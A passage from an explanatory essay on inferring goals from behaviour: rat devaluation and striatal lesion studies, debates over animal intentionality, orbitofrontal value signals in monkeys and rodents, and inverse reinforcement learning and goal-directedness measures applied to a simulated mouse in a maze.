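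Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had earned 100 pellets beforehand, but not if they had earned 500. The usual interpretation is that practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested in 2005 that the brain has both kinds of learner and relies on whichever is more certain. In the example above, the pellet is worth 1, but V is only 0.41 after five presses. After fifty, V is nearly exact, so looking it up avoids recomputing and loses almost no accuracy, unless the pellet's value changes.

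The evidence for the effect of long training is mixed, although *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes it as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally in people. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed less for alcohol if they had just been drinking it, even after at least 100 training sessions (p < 0.001). On average, this reduction had not detectably weakened since session 50, although it had grown in some rats and shrunk in others.

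The type of reward schedule may explain part of this. The alcohol study rewarded a certain proportion of presses, and earlier work had found that such schedules tend to keep pressing goal-directed. Habits form more easily on interval schedules, which reward the first press after a varying delay, so pressing faster earns little extra. The alcohol result counts against the idea that repetition always produces a habit, but the study did not directly repeat the experiments that found one.

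In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Delamater trained rats to perform a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days. On an overall measure, the two groups were equally sensitive to devaluation. Evidently a movement can become automatic, meaning smooth and fast, while still depending on what the animal wants. Sensitivity to devaluation can even increase with training. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found no significant effect of devaluation on rats' pressing after two or eight sessions but a clear effect after sixteen. Long practice can hardly explain the early insensitivity.

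Failures to change behaviour are also hard to interpret when the devaluation is weak, because a person or rat that still somewhat likes the food has reason to keep working for it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers studying people may therefore mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Experimenters can reduce this risk by checking how much of the food the subject still eats. Long training can produce habits in rats, but the number of presses is a poor predictor of whether a habit has formed.

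### Two parts of the striatum

Better evidence that rats have two separate processes comes from brain lesions. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, helps to select and learn actions. In 2004 Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Balleine trained rats on interval schedules, which normally lead to habits, and then paired the sucrose with lithium chloride to make the rats averse to it. In the test without food, rats with intact brains kept pressing the lever, but rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the upper striatum, pressed less. Both groups had come to drink less sucrose, so the lesion had not simply made the aversion stronger.

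In 2005 the same three researchers and Sean Ostlund damaged the rear of the dorsomedial striatum, the inner part, and found the opposite. These rats no longer adjusted their actions when the food lost its value. They also failed to adjust when the experimenters made food just as likely without the action as with it.

Damage to one region therefore removed the habit and left an action that depended on the goal, while damage to the other removed the dependence on the goal. A single process that training strengthens or weakens would not easily explain both results. The lesions do not show whether the dorsomedial striatum stores anything like p or u, because damage there could also interrupt a process that takes place mostly elsewhere. The researchers needed the devaluation test to interpret the lesions, because a rat with either kind of damage can still learn to press a lever for food.

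### Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria

Sensitivity to devaluation does not show that a rat knows what pressing does. Suppose the lever merely reminds the rat of pellets, and the rat approaches it if the memory is pleasant and stays away if it is unpleasant. This rat would also press less after the pellets were devalued, without representing pressing as a way to get them.

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson say that their 1990 paper, *The Intentionality of Animal Action*, argued that an animal's action warrants an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it rests on a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action brings it about, combined rationally. Devaluing the outcome tests for the desire. To test for the belief, an experimenter changes the relation between the action and the outcome. On an omission schedule, for example,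 responding cancels food that would otherwise have arrived.

Hurley's *Making sense of animals* compares how rats approach a food tray with how they press a lever for food. Rats approach the tray less as soon as the food is spoiled, but they keep approaching even when doing so prevents the food from coming. They press the lever less when pressing stops producing food, but after the food is devalued they may need to taste it again before they press less. By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, lever pressing can therefore count as intentional, but approaching the tray cannot.

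### Allen and Bekoff's objection

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff replied in 1995 that these criteria were too strict and took too little account of animals' evolutionary history and natural surroundings. They also argued that nobody can separately test the claim that an animal has a certain belief, because an apparent failure can always be blamed on some other assumption.

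The argument about omission schedules concerned an experiment by Wayne Hershberger in which a food bowl moved away from chicks that ran towards it. The chicks kept running towards it, and Heyes and Dickinson took this as a sign that no belief about the consequences guided them. But the chicks reached the food about 30% of the time, and Allen and Bekoff suggested that this might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching the bowl leads to food.

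Heyes and Dickinson answered with a record of one pigeon's pecks over 40 trials. A small visual signal had previously predicted food, so the bird pecked at it. When pecking began to cancel the food, the bird gradually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice. If occasional success had sustained a belief that pecking brought food, the pecking should have recovered after trials in which the bird pecked and was fed. Instead, it recovered after trials in which the bird was fed without pecking, which should have taught it not to peck. This answers the proposed explanation well, though the evidence comes from a pigeon and not Hershberger's chicks.

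Heyes and Dickinson agreed that no single experiment is decisive, and gave an example in which their own test would mislead. Rats work harder for sugar solution when thirsty than when hungry only if they have previously drunk it while thirsty. A researcher who tested rats without that experience would see no change and might wrongly conclude that their behaviour was not intentional. Heyes and Dickinson worried more that people find explanations in terms of belief and desire so natural that they may never give them up. They wanted researchers to specify in advance what would count against such an explanation, since otherwise people might also use it to explain why sunflowers turn towards the light.

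Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, agrees with the critics that the standard is too strict. He thinks that complex reasoning about means and ends requires learning how rewards depend on actions, but that an animal could act on simpler belief-like and desire-like states without such learning. He prefers a vaguer standard, that the behaviour be so flexible, complex and apparently intelligent that no other explanation is feasible. The risk is that a simpler explanation exists but has not yet been found, as one of his own examples shows. Portia spiders take long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and seem to scan the route before they set off. Experiments showed that they steer by a rule of thumb based on horizontal lines in their field of view. Before those experiments, the spiders might well have met Okasha's standard.

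The criterion's dependence on the laboratory is a more serious problem. Piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near their young, and Ristau has argued that the bird wants to lead the intruder away. An experimenter can put a rat off food pellets with one injection, but has no comparable way to make a plover stop valuing its chicks. A criterion that works for food rewards may therefore leave much of an animal's behaviour untested. Allen later wrote in *Is anyone a cognitive ethologist?* that laboratory animals are in a real sense "artifacts" of how people raise and train them, and he doubted that findings from one unusual group of captive chimpanzees would apply to all chimpanzees.

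But Heyes and Dickinson had a strong reason for using unnatural conditions. Natural selection can make an animal's behaviour look rational in the environment where it evolved, even if the animal represents no goal. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the usual relation between action and outcome. Such a test can identify the process behind an action in the animals tested. It can't establish how often wild rats act from habit, and a plover that nobody can test this way may still have a goal.

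### What the lever test leaves open

An action that passes both tests might still come from something very simple. The second learner meets the devaluation criterion by changing u, and it meets the other criterion if it revises p whenever pressing stops producing pellets. Some philosophers would call p a rudimentary belief and u a rudimentary desire. Others would say that the program only behaves as if it had them. Okasha argues that animal experiments cannot settle this dispute if "as if" means behaving exactly like a creature with real beliefs and desires, because no behavioural test could then detect the difference. Heyes and Dickinson's experiments address the more tractable question of whether an action depends on the current value of its outcome and on whether the action produces that outcome.

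The tests also do not establish whether the rat feels any desire for the pellet. A program that revised u only when a pellet arrived would show the same delay as the rat, so the rat's need for a second taste does not show that it must feel disgust before it can stop wanting the food. Hurley argues that animals can act for reasons of their own, but sets consciousness aside and holds that even a person's reason for acting can be unconscious.

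## Monkeys choosing between juices: the search for utility in the brain

Outcome devaluation can show that a rat's lever pressing depends on how much it values the food, but not how its brain would weigh that food against something else. The brain might assign each option a value on a single scale and choose the option with the highest value. The utility function that an observer infers from the animal's choices would then correspond to a physical quantity that researchers could measure with electrodes. Neuroeconomists, who study the brain processes behind such choices, have looked for this quantity mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Much of their evidence comes from monkeys choosing between juices.

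### Reading a value from choices

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published an experiment that much of this research builds on. Monkeys chose between two juices, in amounts that changed from trial to trial. A monkey that prefers grape juice to apple juice takes the grape when the amounts are equal, but takes the apple when the amount of apple is sufficiently larger. If it is equally likely to choose one drop of grape or three drops of apple, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to that monkey, and the relative value of grape to apple is 3.

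Monkeys are inconsistent near this point, so researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to hundreds of choices. In a version that Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory often uses, the probability of choosing apple is

Φ(η × ln(q/ρ))

Here q is the number of drops of apple on offer for each drop of grape, ρ is the relative value, and η is the steepness of the curve. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. With a relative value of 3, a steep curve and a shallower one give these chances of choosing apple:

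| Drops of apple per drop of grape | Steepness 2 | Steepness 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 14% |
| 2 | 21% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 72% | 61% |
| 6 | 92% | 76% |

Two monkeys with these curves would place the same relative value on the juices, but the second would more often choose the one it valued less. An experiment on the brain can therefore change what the juices seem to be worth, how reliably the monkey chooses between them, or both.

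### Three kinds of neuron

Once the relative value is known, every offer can be expressed in drops of apple. Two trials with the same monkey might look like this:

| Offer | Value of grape | Value of apple | Chosen juice | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 6 apple | 3 | 6 | apple | 6 |
| 2 grape or 4 apple | 6 | 4 | grape | 6 |

Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex showed neurons that tracked each of these quantities. "Offer value" neurons track the value of one of the juices, whether or not the monkey takes it. "Chosen value" neurons track the value of whatever the monkey takes, so they would respond equally on these two trials. "Chosen juice" neurons indicate only which juice the monkey takes. The responses did not depend on which side of the screen an offer appeared or which way the monkey had to move its eyes. By contrast, the worm's AWC neurons did not track the value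 of either food.

In a follow-up experiment, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons whose response to a juice did not depend on the alternative offered. *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (Harvard Gazette, 2007) compares this to a diner whose neurons respond to steak the same way whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. Such fixed values would keep choices transitive.

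However, the neurons adjust to the range of values on offer. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) report in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* that an offer value neuron's firing rate rises linearly with value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range. For example, if the neuron can add at most 20 spikes a second, each drop adds 5 when offers go up to 4 drops and 2 when they go up to 10. If the brain compared firing rates directly, its preferences would change whenever the range changed. The monkeys' preferences did not change, so Rustichini and colleagues concluded that the decision circuit corrects for the adjustment.

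### Adding current to the value signal

A neuron can track value without influencing the choice, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without controlling it. Valuable offers also attract attention and prompt more vigorous movement, so a neuron involved in attention or movement might look like a value neuron.

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, therefore stimulated the area with electric current. Neurons for the two juices lie close together, so the current excites both kinds. If the circuit corrects for range, the effects need not cancel, because an extra spike adds more value when the range is wide. Suppose grape varies up to 3 drops, worth 9 drops of apple, and apple varies up to 6. A current that adds a tenth of each neuron's firing range would add the equivalent of 0.9 drops of apple to the value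 of the grape and 0.6 to that of the apple, so the monkey should choose grape more often. If apple instead varied up to 12 drops, the current would add 1.2 to its value, and the monkey should choose apple more often.

In 96 sessions with two monkeys, a current of 50 microamps shifted choices in the predicted direction. The shift in relative value correlated with the difference between the ranges (r of at least 0.34, p < 0.001). This accounts for only about 12% of the variation between sessions, but other results make the explanation more convincing. In 33 cases, the experimenters ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and the electrode in the same place, changing only the ranges, and the shift tended to change as predicted (p = 0.007). The correlation was also no weaker in 31 sessions when the monkeys had split their choices almost evenly, so they were probably not just defaulting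 to a favourite juice when the current disturbed them.

When the juices were offered one after the other, a stronger current of 125 microamps instead made choices more variable if it was applied during the second offer, but not during the first. The monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both, so this suggested that the current was disrupting the comparison. The current might also have spread to nearby nerve fibres and disrupted another area.

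To reduce this risk, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa used only 5 to 15 microamps, on half the trials in each session (*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, 2022). In 42 sessions with current during the second offer, the curves became shallower while the relative value stayed about the same. In 49 sessions with current during the first offer, the steepness did not change significantly. Error rates and response times did not change either, which is evidence that the monkeys had not lost interest. The area therefore seems to contribute to comparing the juices, though the result doesn't show that it compares a single number for each.

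### Switching the area off

If the orbitofrontal cortex supplies the values, disabling it should impair choices. Experimenters can test this in rodents with optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose between food pellets with flavours such as banana and bacon. Symbols on two touchscreens showed the flavour and number of pellets. If the medial orbitofrontal cortex assigned values to the flavours, silencing it should have made the rats value the flavours more equally, moving the relative value towards 1.

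It stayed at 1.65 with the laser on or off, and the experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. The steepness of the curves did not change significantly either. Silencing the same area did reduce how long these rats kept working as each reward took more work to earn, so the method was evidently affecting the brain. The same laboratory had earlier silenced the lateral part without changing rats' choices. Gardner and colleagues concluded that several overlapping circuits probably support such choices. That would explain how an area could normally contribute to choice without being necessary for it. Because they silenced the two parts in separate experiments, one may also have compensated for the other.

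Mice gave the opposite result. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) offered them water and sugar water, using odours to indicate each drink and its amount. In one session, a mouse valued a unit of its preferred drink at 2.2 units of the other. When the researchers used light to silence the lateral orbital area in seven mice, relative values moved erratically from session to session and every mouse's choices became more variable. The light had no detectable effect on three mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein needed for the silencing.

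In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) then found that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex affected how rats chose between blackcurrant and lemon water. It made them less likely to take the larger reward and disrupted their preferences between flavours. Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, which rats need to adjust their actions when food loses its value, also made them less likely to take the larger reward but left their flavour preferences intact. Silencing only the fibres that run from the orbitofrontal cortex to this region had the same two results. Silencing the cortex's fibres to the thalamus, another of its main targets, had no effect.

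Gore and colleagues also trained a program to predict from neural activity which side a rat would choose. On trials when the rat took the larger reward, the prediction from the orbitofrontal cortex led the one from the striatum by an average of 24 milliseconds. When the rat took the smaller reward, the prediction from the striatum led by 45 milliseconds. The 24-millisecond lead had a standard error of 23 milliseconds, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the difference between the two kinds of trial was statistically significant.

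In the rats, neurons in both areas mainly reflected the reward on each side and the side chosen, whereas those in monkeys reflect the juices themselves. The rats still responded faster to cues for larger rewards when their orbitofrontal cortex was switched off and they had no choice to make, so some knowledge of what the cues were worth must have remained available elsewhere in the brain.

Nobody has fully explained why these rodent studies disagree. They used different tasks and silenced somewhat different parts of the brain. Kuwabara and colleagues suggested that seemingly minor differences in design might lead animals to decide in different ways. If so, finding a value signal in one task does not guarantee that the brain uses it in another.

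### Hayden and Niv's case against a common value

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally computes values, in the sense of numbers for how much each option is worth on a single scale covering every kind of good. They accept that the brain can compute something like this when it has to. But someone comparing flats might just choose the cheapest, or compare price, size and location in turn and take the flat that is best on the most features. Neither procedure adds the features into an overall value. A rule that compares gambles on one feature at a time can even reproduce the choices people typically make in Allais's problem.

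They also question the recordings. Suppose a neuron responds differently to each of three options, for reasons unrelated to value. Three different firing rates can be arranged in six orders, so by chance the response would rise with value in one case out of six and fall with value in another. A researcher who recorded many such neurons would find many apparent value signals. This objection is weaker when each juice comes in several amounts, because arbitrary responses to that many offers are less likely to form a straight line when plotted against value.

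Another objection comes from 1999 recordings in which neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. The neurons might have been adjusting to the range of rewards, but Hayden and Niv think it simpler to say that they signal a preference. A signal that already depends on the alternative cannot easily be the input to a comparison between the two rewards.

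They propose that animals often learn a policy directly, meaning how likely they are to take each action in each situation. In one scheme, a component called the critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation overall, without valuing each action. Another component, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than expected and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor's tendencies to choose them may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then always gets the most juice available, but the actor hasn't stored the fact that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that two drops are better than one. If an experimenter removed the third action, a learner that had stored values would switch to the fourth at once, but this one would have to learn again.

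Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. Suppose the options in the first pair win a point 75% or 25% of the time, and those in the second lose a point 75% or 25% of the time. The worse option in the first pair is then worth 0.25 points on average, and the better option in the second is worth −0.25. When people later had to choose between options like these, they tended to take the one worth less, which they had learned to favour within its own pair. Hayden and Niv argue that value learning cannot explain this. Learning each option's average payoff would not produce this mistake, but people might instead store how much each option's payoff differs from the average of its pair. The worse option in the first pair would then score −0.25 and the better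 option in the second 0.25, which predicts the mistake.

Hayden and Niv's deepest objection is that nobody can measure value independently of choice. If a neuron's firing always matches the animal's preferences, it could be signalling value or just the preference. If the firing sometimes departs from those preferences, a researcher needs some other reason to trust the neuron over the choices. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". They suggest testing whether the signal behaves like a quantity, for example whether a new combination of two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice produces the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 millilitres. They knew of no such test when they wrote.

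### Comparing features before adding them up

Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, tested a related idea by giving two monkeys options that differed in sweetness and in the probability of getting the drink. Separate bars showed the two features, and a taller bar sometimes meant a better feature and sometimes a worse one. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars followed different rules and so did the two probability bars, but not when both sweetness bars followed one rule and both probability bars followed the other. This is what one would expect if they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability.

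Only about 10% of the 322 recorded neurons represented both features of the chosen option as a combined value at any one time, while 20–30% represented just one feature. When the monkey looked at a feature, neurons responded to its value, reduced according to the value of the same feature in the other option. Hayden (2025), in *Compare first, evaluate later*, therefore argued that the brain may compare options before evaluating them, the reverse of the order in standard theories.

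The monkeys' choices alone could not have revealed this order. The best-fitting model added the two features, whereas expected utility theory would multiply them. Suppose both features have equal weight, and one option scores 4 for sweetness and 2 for probability, while the other scores 2 and 5. A brain that first adds up each option's scores gets 6 and 7, and chooses the second option. A brain that first compares the options on each feature finds the first option ahead by 2 on sweetness and behind by 3 on probability, and also chooses the second. The same utility function describes both brains' choices perfectly, but only the first brain computes the totals 6 and 7.

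The separate bars may have encouraged the monkeys to compare the options one feature at a time, and some neurons did combine the features. So the result is better evidence that the area can produce a choice without computing overall values than that it always does.

### What would count as finding a utility

To count as a utility, a signal would have to keep tracking the values inferred from choices when the context changes. Recent recordings from monkeys are encouraging. In an experiment published in March 2026, neither the monkeys' preferences nor the responses in their orbitofrontal cortex changed with the number of options on the menu, whereas the hummingbirds' preferences did. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, used the method of the holiday lotteries to find gambles between which each of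 two macaques was indifferent. Neurons in the amygdala, another region involved in reward, responded equally to such gambles, even in a task that required no choice, which makes it less likely that the responses only reflected a decision. But a common currency should also cover goods as different as food and rest, which neither experiment compared.

The brain would also have to use the signal to choose. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller and colleagues silenced the orbitofrontal cortex at different moments while rats made choices and learned from the outcomes. Silencing it during the choice had no effect, but silencing it around the outcome impaired learning. A brain can therefore use a value signal for something other than the current choice. The range-dependent bias in monkeys is stronger evidence that the brain uses the signal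 to choose, because added electrical current changed which juice the monkeys took in the direction the theory had predicted.

Finally, the signal should help to explain the animal's errors. Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, studied monkeys that favoured whichever juice they saw second. Offer value neurons showed no sign of a higher value for the second juice, and the bias appeared only in neurons involved in the comparison. By this measure, the monkeys sometimes took the offer they valued less. An observer who saw only the choices could instead say that a juice is worth more when it comes second, and treat the bias as a preference. Choices were also noisier when the juices came one after the other. Offer value signals were weaker in those trials, though the statistical evidence for this was modest (p = 0.02 on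 one test and 0.06 on another).

This partly answers the relativity problem, because a signal matched to choices in some trials can fail to match them in others. The answer works only if the neurons track value and not just the amount of juice, since a signal that tracked only amount would also stay the same whichever offer came second. Value and amount normally rise together within a session. Another experiment separated them by letting monkeys drink until they cared less for one of two rewards. Responses in the orbitofrontal cortex then fell along with the value inferred from the monkeys' choices, as expected if the neurons track what a reward is worth to the monkey at the time.

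## A simulated mouse in a maze: what a policy reveals about its goal

A neuroscientist can record only some of a monkey's neurons and a limited number of its choices. An observer of a simulated animal can repeat any situation as often as necessary to learn the animal's whole policy, and can also know the exact rules of its world. Simulations therefore show how much an observer can learn about a goal from behaviour under the best possible conditions. AI researchers often use a simulated maze containing a mouse that may or may not want cheese.

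In the simplest version, the mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or the right end. It can tell which end has the cheese, and it moves left or right. Suppose it always moves towards the cheese.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the environment, and training produces a policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, an observer who knows the environment and the policy looks for a reward function that the policy maximises.

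Usually, infinitely many reward functions fit the same policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. Doubling every reward or adding 10 to each would not change what the mouse does, just as rescaling the utilities of the holidays changed no choices. A reward function that gives every state the same number is more of a problem because it makes every policy optimal. No observation can rule it out, so Amin and Singh assume that the agent cares about something.

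The remaining ambiguity arises because a single environment offers too few choices. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through it when that adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, it must place some value on y.

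An experimenter who could decide where every action leads would need few experiments to work out an agent's rewards. Suppose there are 100 states. The experimenter pairs them up and lets the agent choose, in each pair, between staying where it is and moving to the other state. Each round eliminates half the remaining candidates for the best state, so seven rounds find it, and seven more find the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds, as with the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and seven rounds determine every reward to within 1% of the range.

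Real experimenters have less power. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried many ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze, and even the best was off by more than 5 on at least one square. Choosing a series of mazes to narrow down the possible rewards worked better. All these results assume that the agent behaves optimally.

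### The mouse that hates cheese

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption because people make systematic mistakes. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. A planner can be excellent, biased or perverse. The observer sees only the policy, and at least three combinations fit the mouse that always moves towards the cheese:

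| Mouse | Reward for moving towards the cheese | Reward for moving away | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-lover | 1 | 0 | takes the action with the higher reward |
| Cheese-hater | −1 | 0 | takes the action with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | moves towards the cheese whatever the rewards are |

Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner might ignore rewards. Testing the mouse in new mazes may not help. The cheese-hating mouse will go to the cheese in every maze, so an experimenter who used Amin and Singh's procedure would confidently conclude that it loves cheese.

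Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the cheese-hater. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Running a planner on a reward function gives the policy, so the policy cannot take much longer to describe than the simplest pair that fits it. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into the indifferent pair, in which the planner outputs that policy and every reward is zero. The indifferent pair is therefore always close to the simplest possible. So is a pair that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does, like the utility function of the stone in the field. Adding two minus signs to a program for the cheese-lover gives a program for the cheese-hater, so the two are almost equally simple.

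For people, Armstrong and Mindermann think simplicity may favour the wrong answer. An accurate description of a person's planner would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. They conjecture that such a description is much longer than the degenerate ones. The results about complexity also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the intended description is the shortest.

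Natural selection does not rule out the cheese-hater, because the cheese-hater eats exactly as well as the cheese-lover. If a desire is just whatever a creature tends to bring about, a mouse that reliably seeks out cheese cannot hate it, and the two are the same mouse. That definition is reasonable for a mouse that never errs, but it does not help when some of the behaviour may be mistaken. If a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the other moves could be mistakes, or the mouse could like variety. Similarly, someone who keeps smoking may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing.

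Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that mistakes are random and become rarer the more serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this assumption can give wrong answers when someone repeats the same mistake. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions cannot come from observation alone. A machine built to serve people by inferring their wishes would need them too, because if it inferred the opposite of what people want, it would work to bring about what they like least.

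### A score for goal-directedness

An observer can also compare how well a goal and some other explanation predict the behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two explanations for the path of a triangle on a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the first, the triangle is an agent heading for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. Under the second, it is a device whose next move depends only on its last move and what is in the square ahead. They started with equal odds and updated them by Bayes' rule. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were more than 900 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device explanation was much more probable. But the only goals on the list were the four balloons, so a triangle whose goal was to stay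 near the walls would probably be classed as a device.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead compare a goal with random choice. Following Dennett's intentional stance, they judge a goal by how well it predicts behaviour. To score the mouse, they first propose a utility function U, here 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. They then need to know what a mouse with this utility function would do, without assuming that it is perfectly competent. For each level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which is why they call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single decision, these policies choose action a with probability

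p(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / (sum of exp(β × U) over all the actions)

The number β describes how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes more certain to take the best action. The score is

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln p(a) − ln(1/k)]

where k is the number of actions and the average is over what the mouse really does. If there are several decisions, the terms for each are added together.

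Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives this move a probability of 80%, which happens when β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The average of ln p(a) is then

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random choice between two actions gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms. Other mice score as follows:

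| Chance of moving towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score measures how much evidence each choice provides against random behaviour. If a mouse goes to the cheese eight times out of ten, those choices are about seven times as probable under the model with the goal as under coin-flipping, because exp(10 × 0.19) is roughly 7.

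A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative when the mouse does worse than chance. This would distinguish seeking from avoiding, but it would not distinguish the cheese-lover from the cheese-hater, because they make the same moves.

If the observer does not know the utility function, the method searches a set of candidates for the one with the highest score. The observer still has to decide what utility may depend on. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, every policy that never varies gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

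The researchers tried this search on a simulated agent that had to reach a corner of a windy grid without falling off a cliff. As they extended the goal from one square to four, the best policy scored lower against the actual reward, because the goal was easier to reach and reaching it was weaker evidence of trying. Its score against the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal square, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the one the researchers had set.

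### No cheese, a stone and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples alter the maze. If the maze has no cheese, all paths are equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the goal. A stone in place of the mouse cannot move, so its random and optimal behaviour are also the same. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns.

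MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for a utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone example, and that the score without cheese is 0. They object that 0 is then the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. But the score measures evidence, and a maze without cheese provides none about whether a mouse wants cheese. The black hole is a better example, because the score depends on how the observer describes the outcomes. The mouse scores 0 if falling in from the left and from the right count as the same outcome, but a mouse that always turns left can score 0.69 if they count as different outcomes.

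Rajcic and Søgaard also want a measure to distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. A mouse that wanted the cheese but couldn't smell it might choose at random and score 0. They mention a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first tests what a system can do, then compares its performance with the best it could achieve with those abilities. This would help with the mouse only if the observer had another way to test its sense of smell.

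Deciding how finely to specify the goal is harder. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, anything edible or anything yellow. In the corridor, all these goals predict the same moves and get the same score. An experimenter can separate some of them by putting a yellow block at one end and white cheese at the other, but Rajcic and Søgaard can always ask about a further distinction, such as whether the mouse would accept buffalo cheese or wait until tomorrow. Scientists face a similar problem with any hypothesis, and usually test the distinctions that matter for the predictions they need. Doing the same here would specify the goal finely enough for some purpose, but would not identify the mouse's one true goal.

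The last example has two mice that move at the same time, each trying to take the other's choice into account. The formula relies on a causal diagram that cannot contain loops, but here each mouse's choice depends on the other's. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just bad at following a scent. Game theorists have diagrams for such situations and can look for strategies that are best replies to each other, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could instead hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the maze, but the other mouse's score would then apply only when it faces that policy.

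Rajcic and Søgaard are still open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions. They are also sceptical about finding goals inside a system, partly because they tried and failed to read goals from the weights of small networks.

### Moving the cheese

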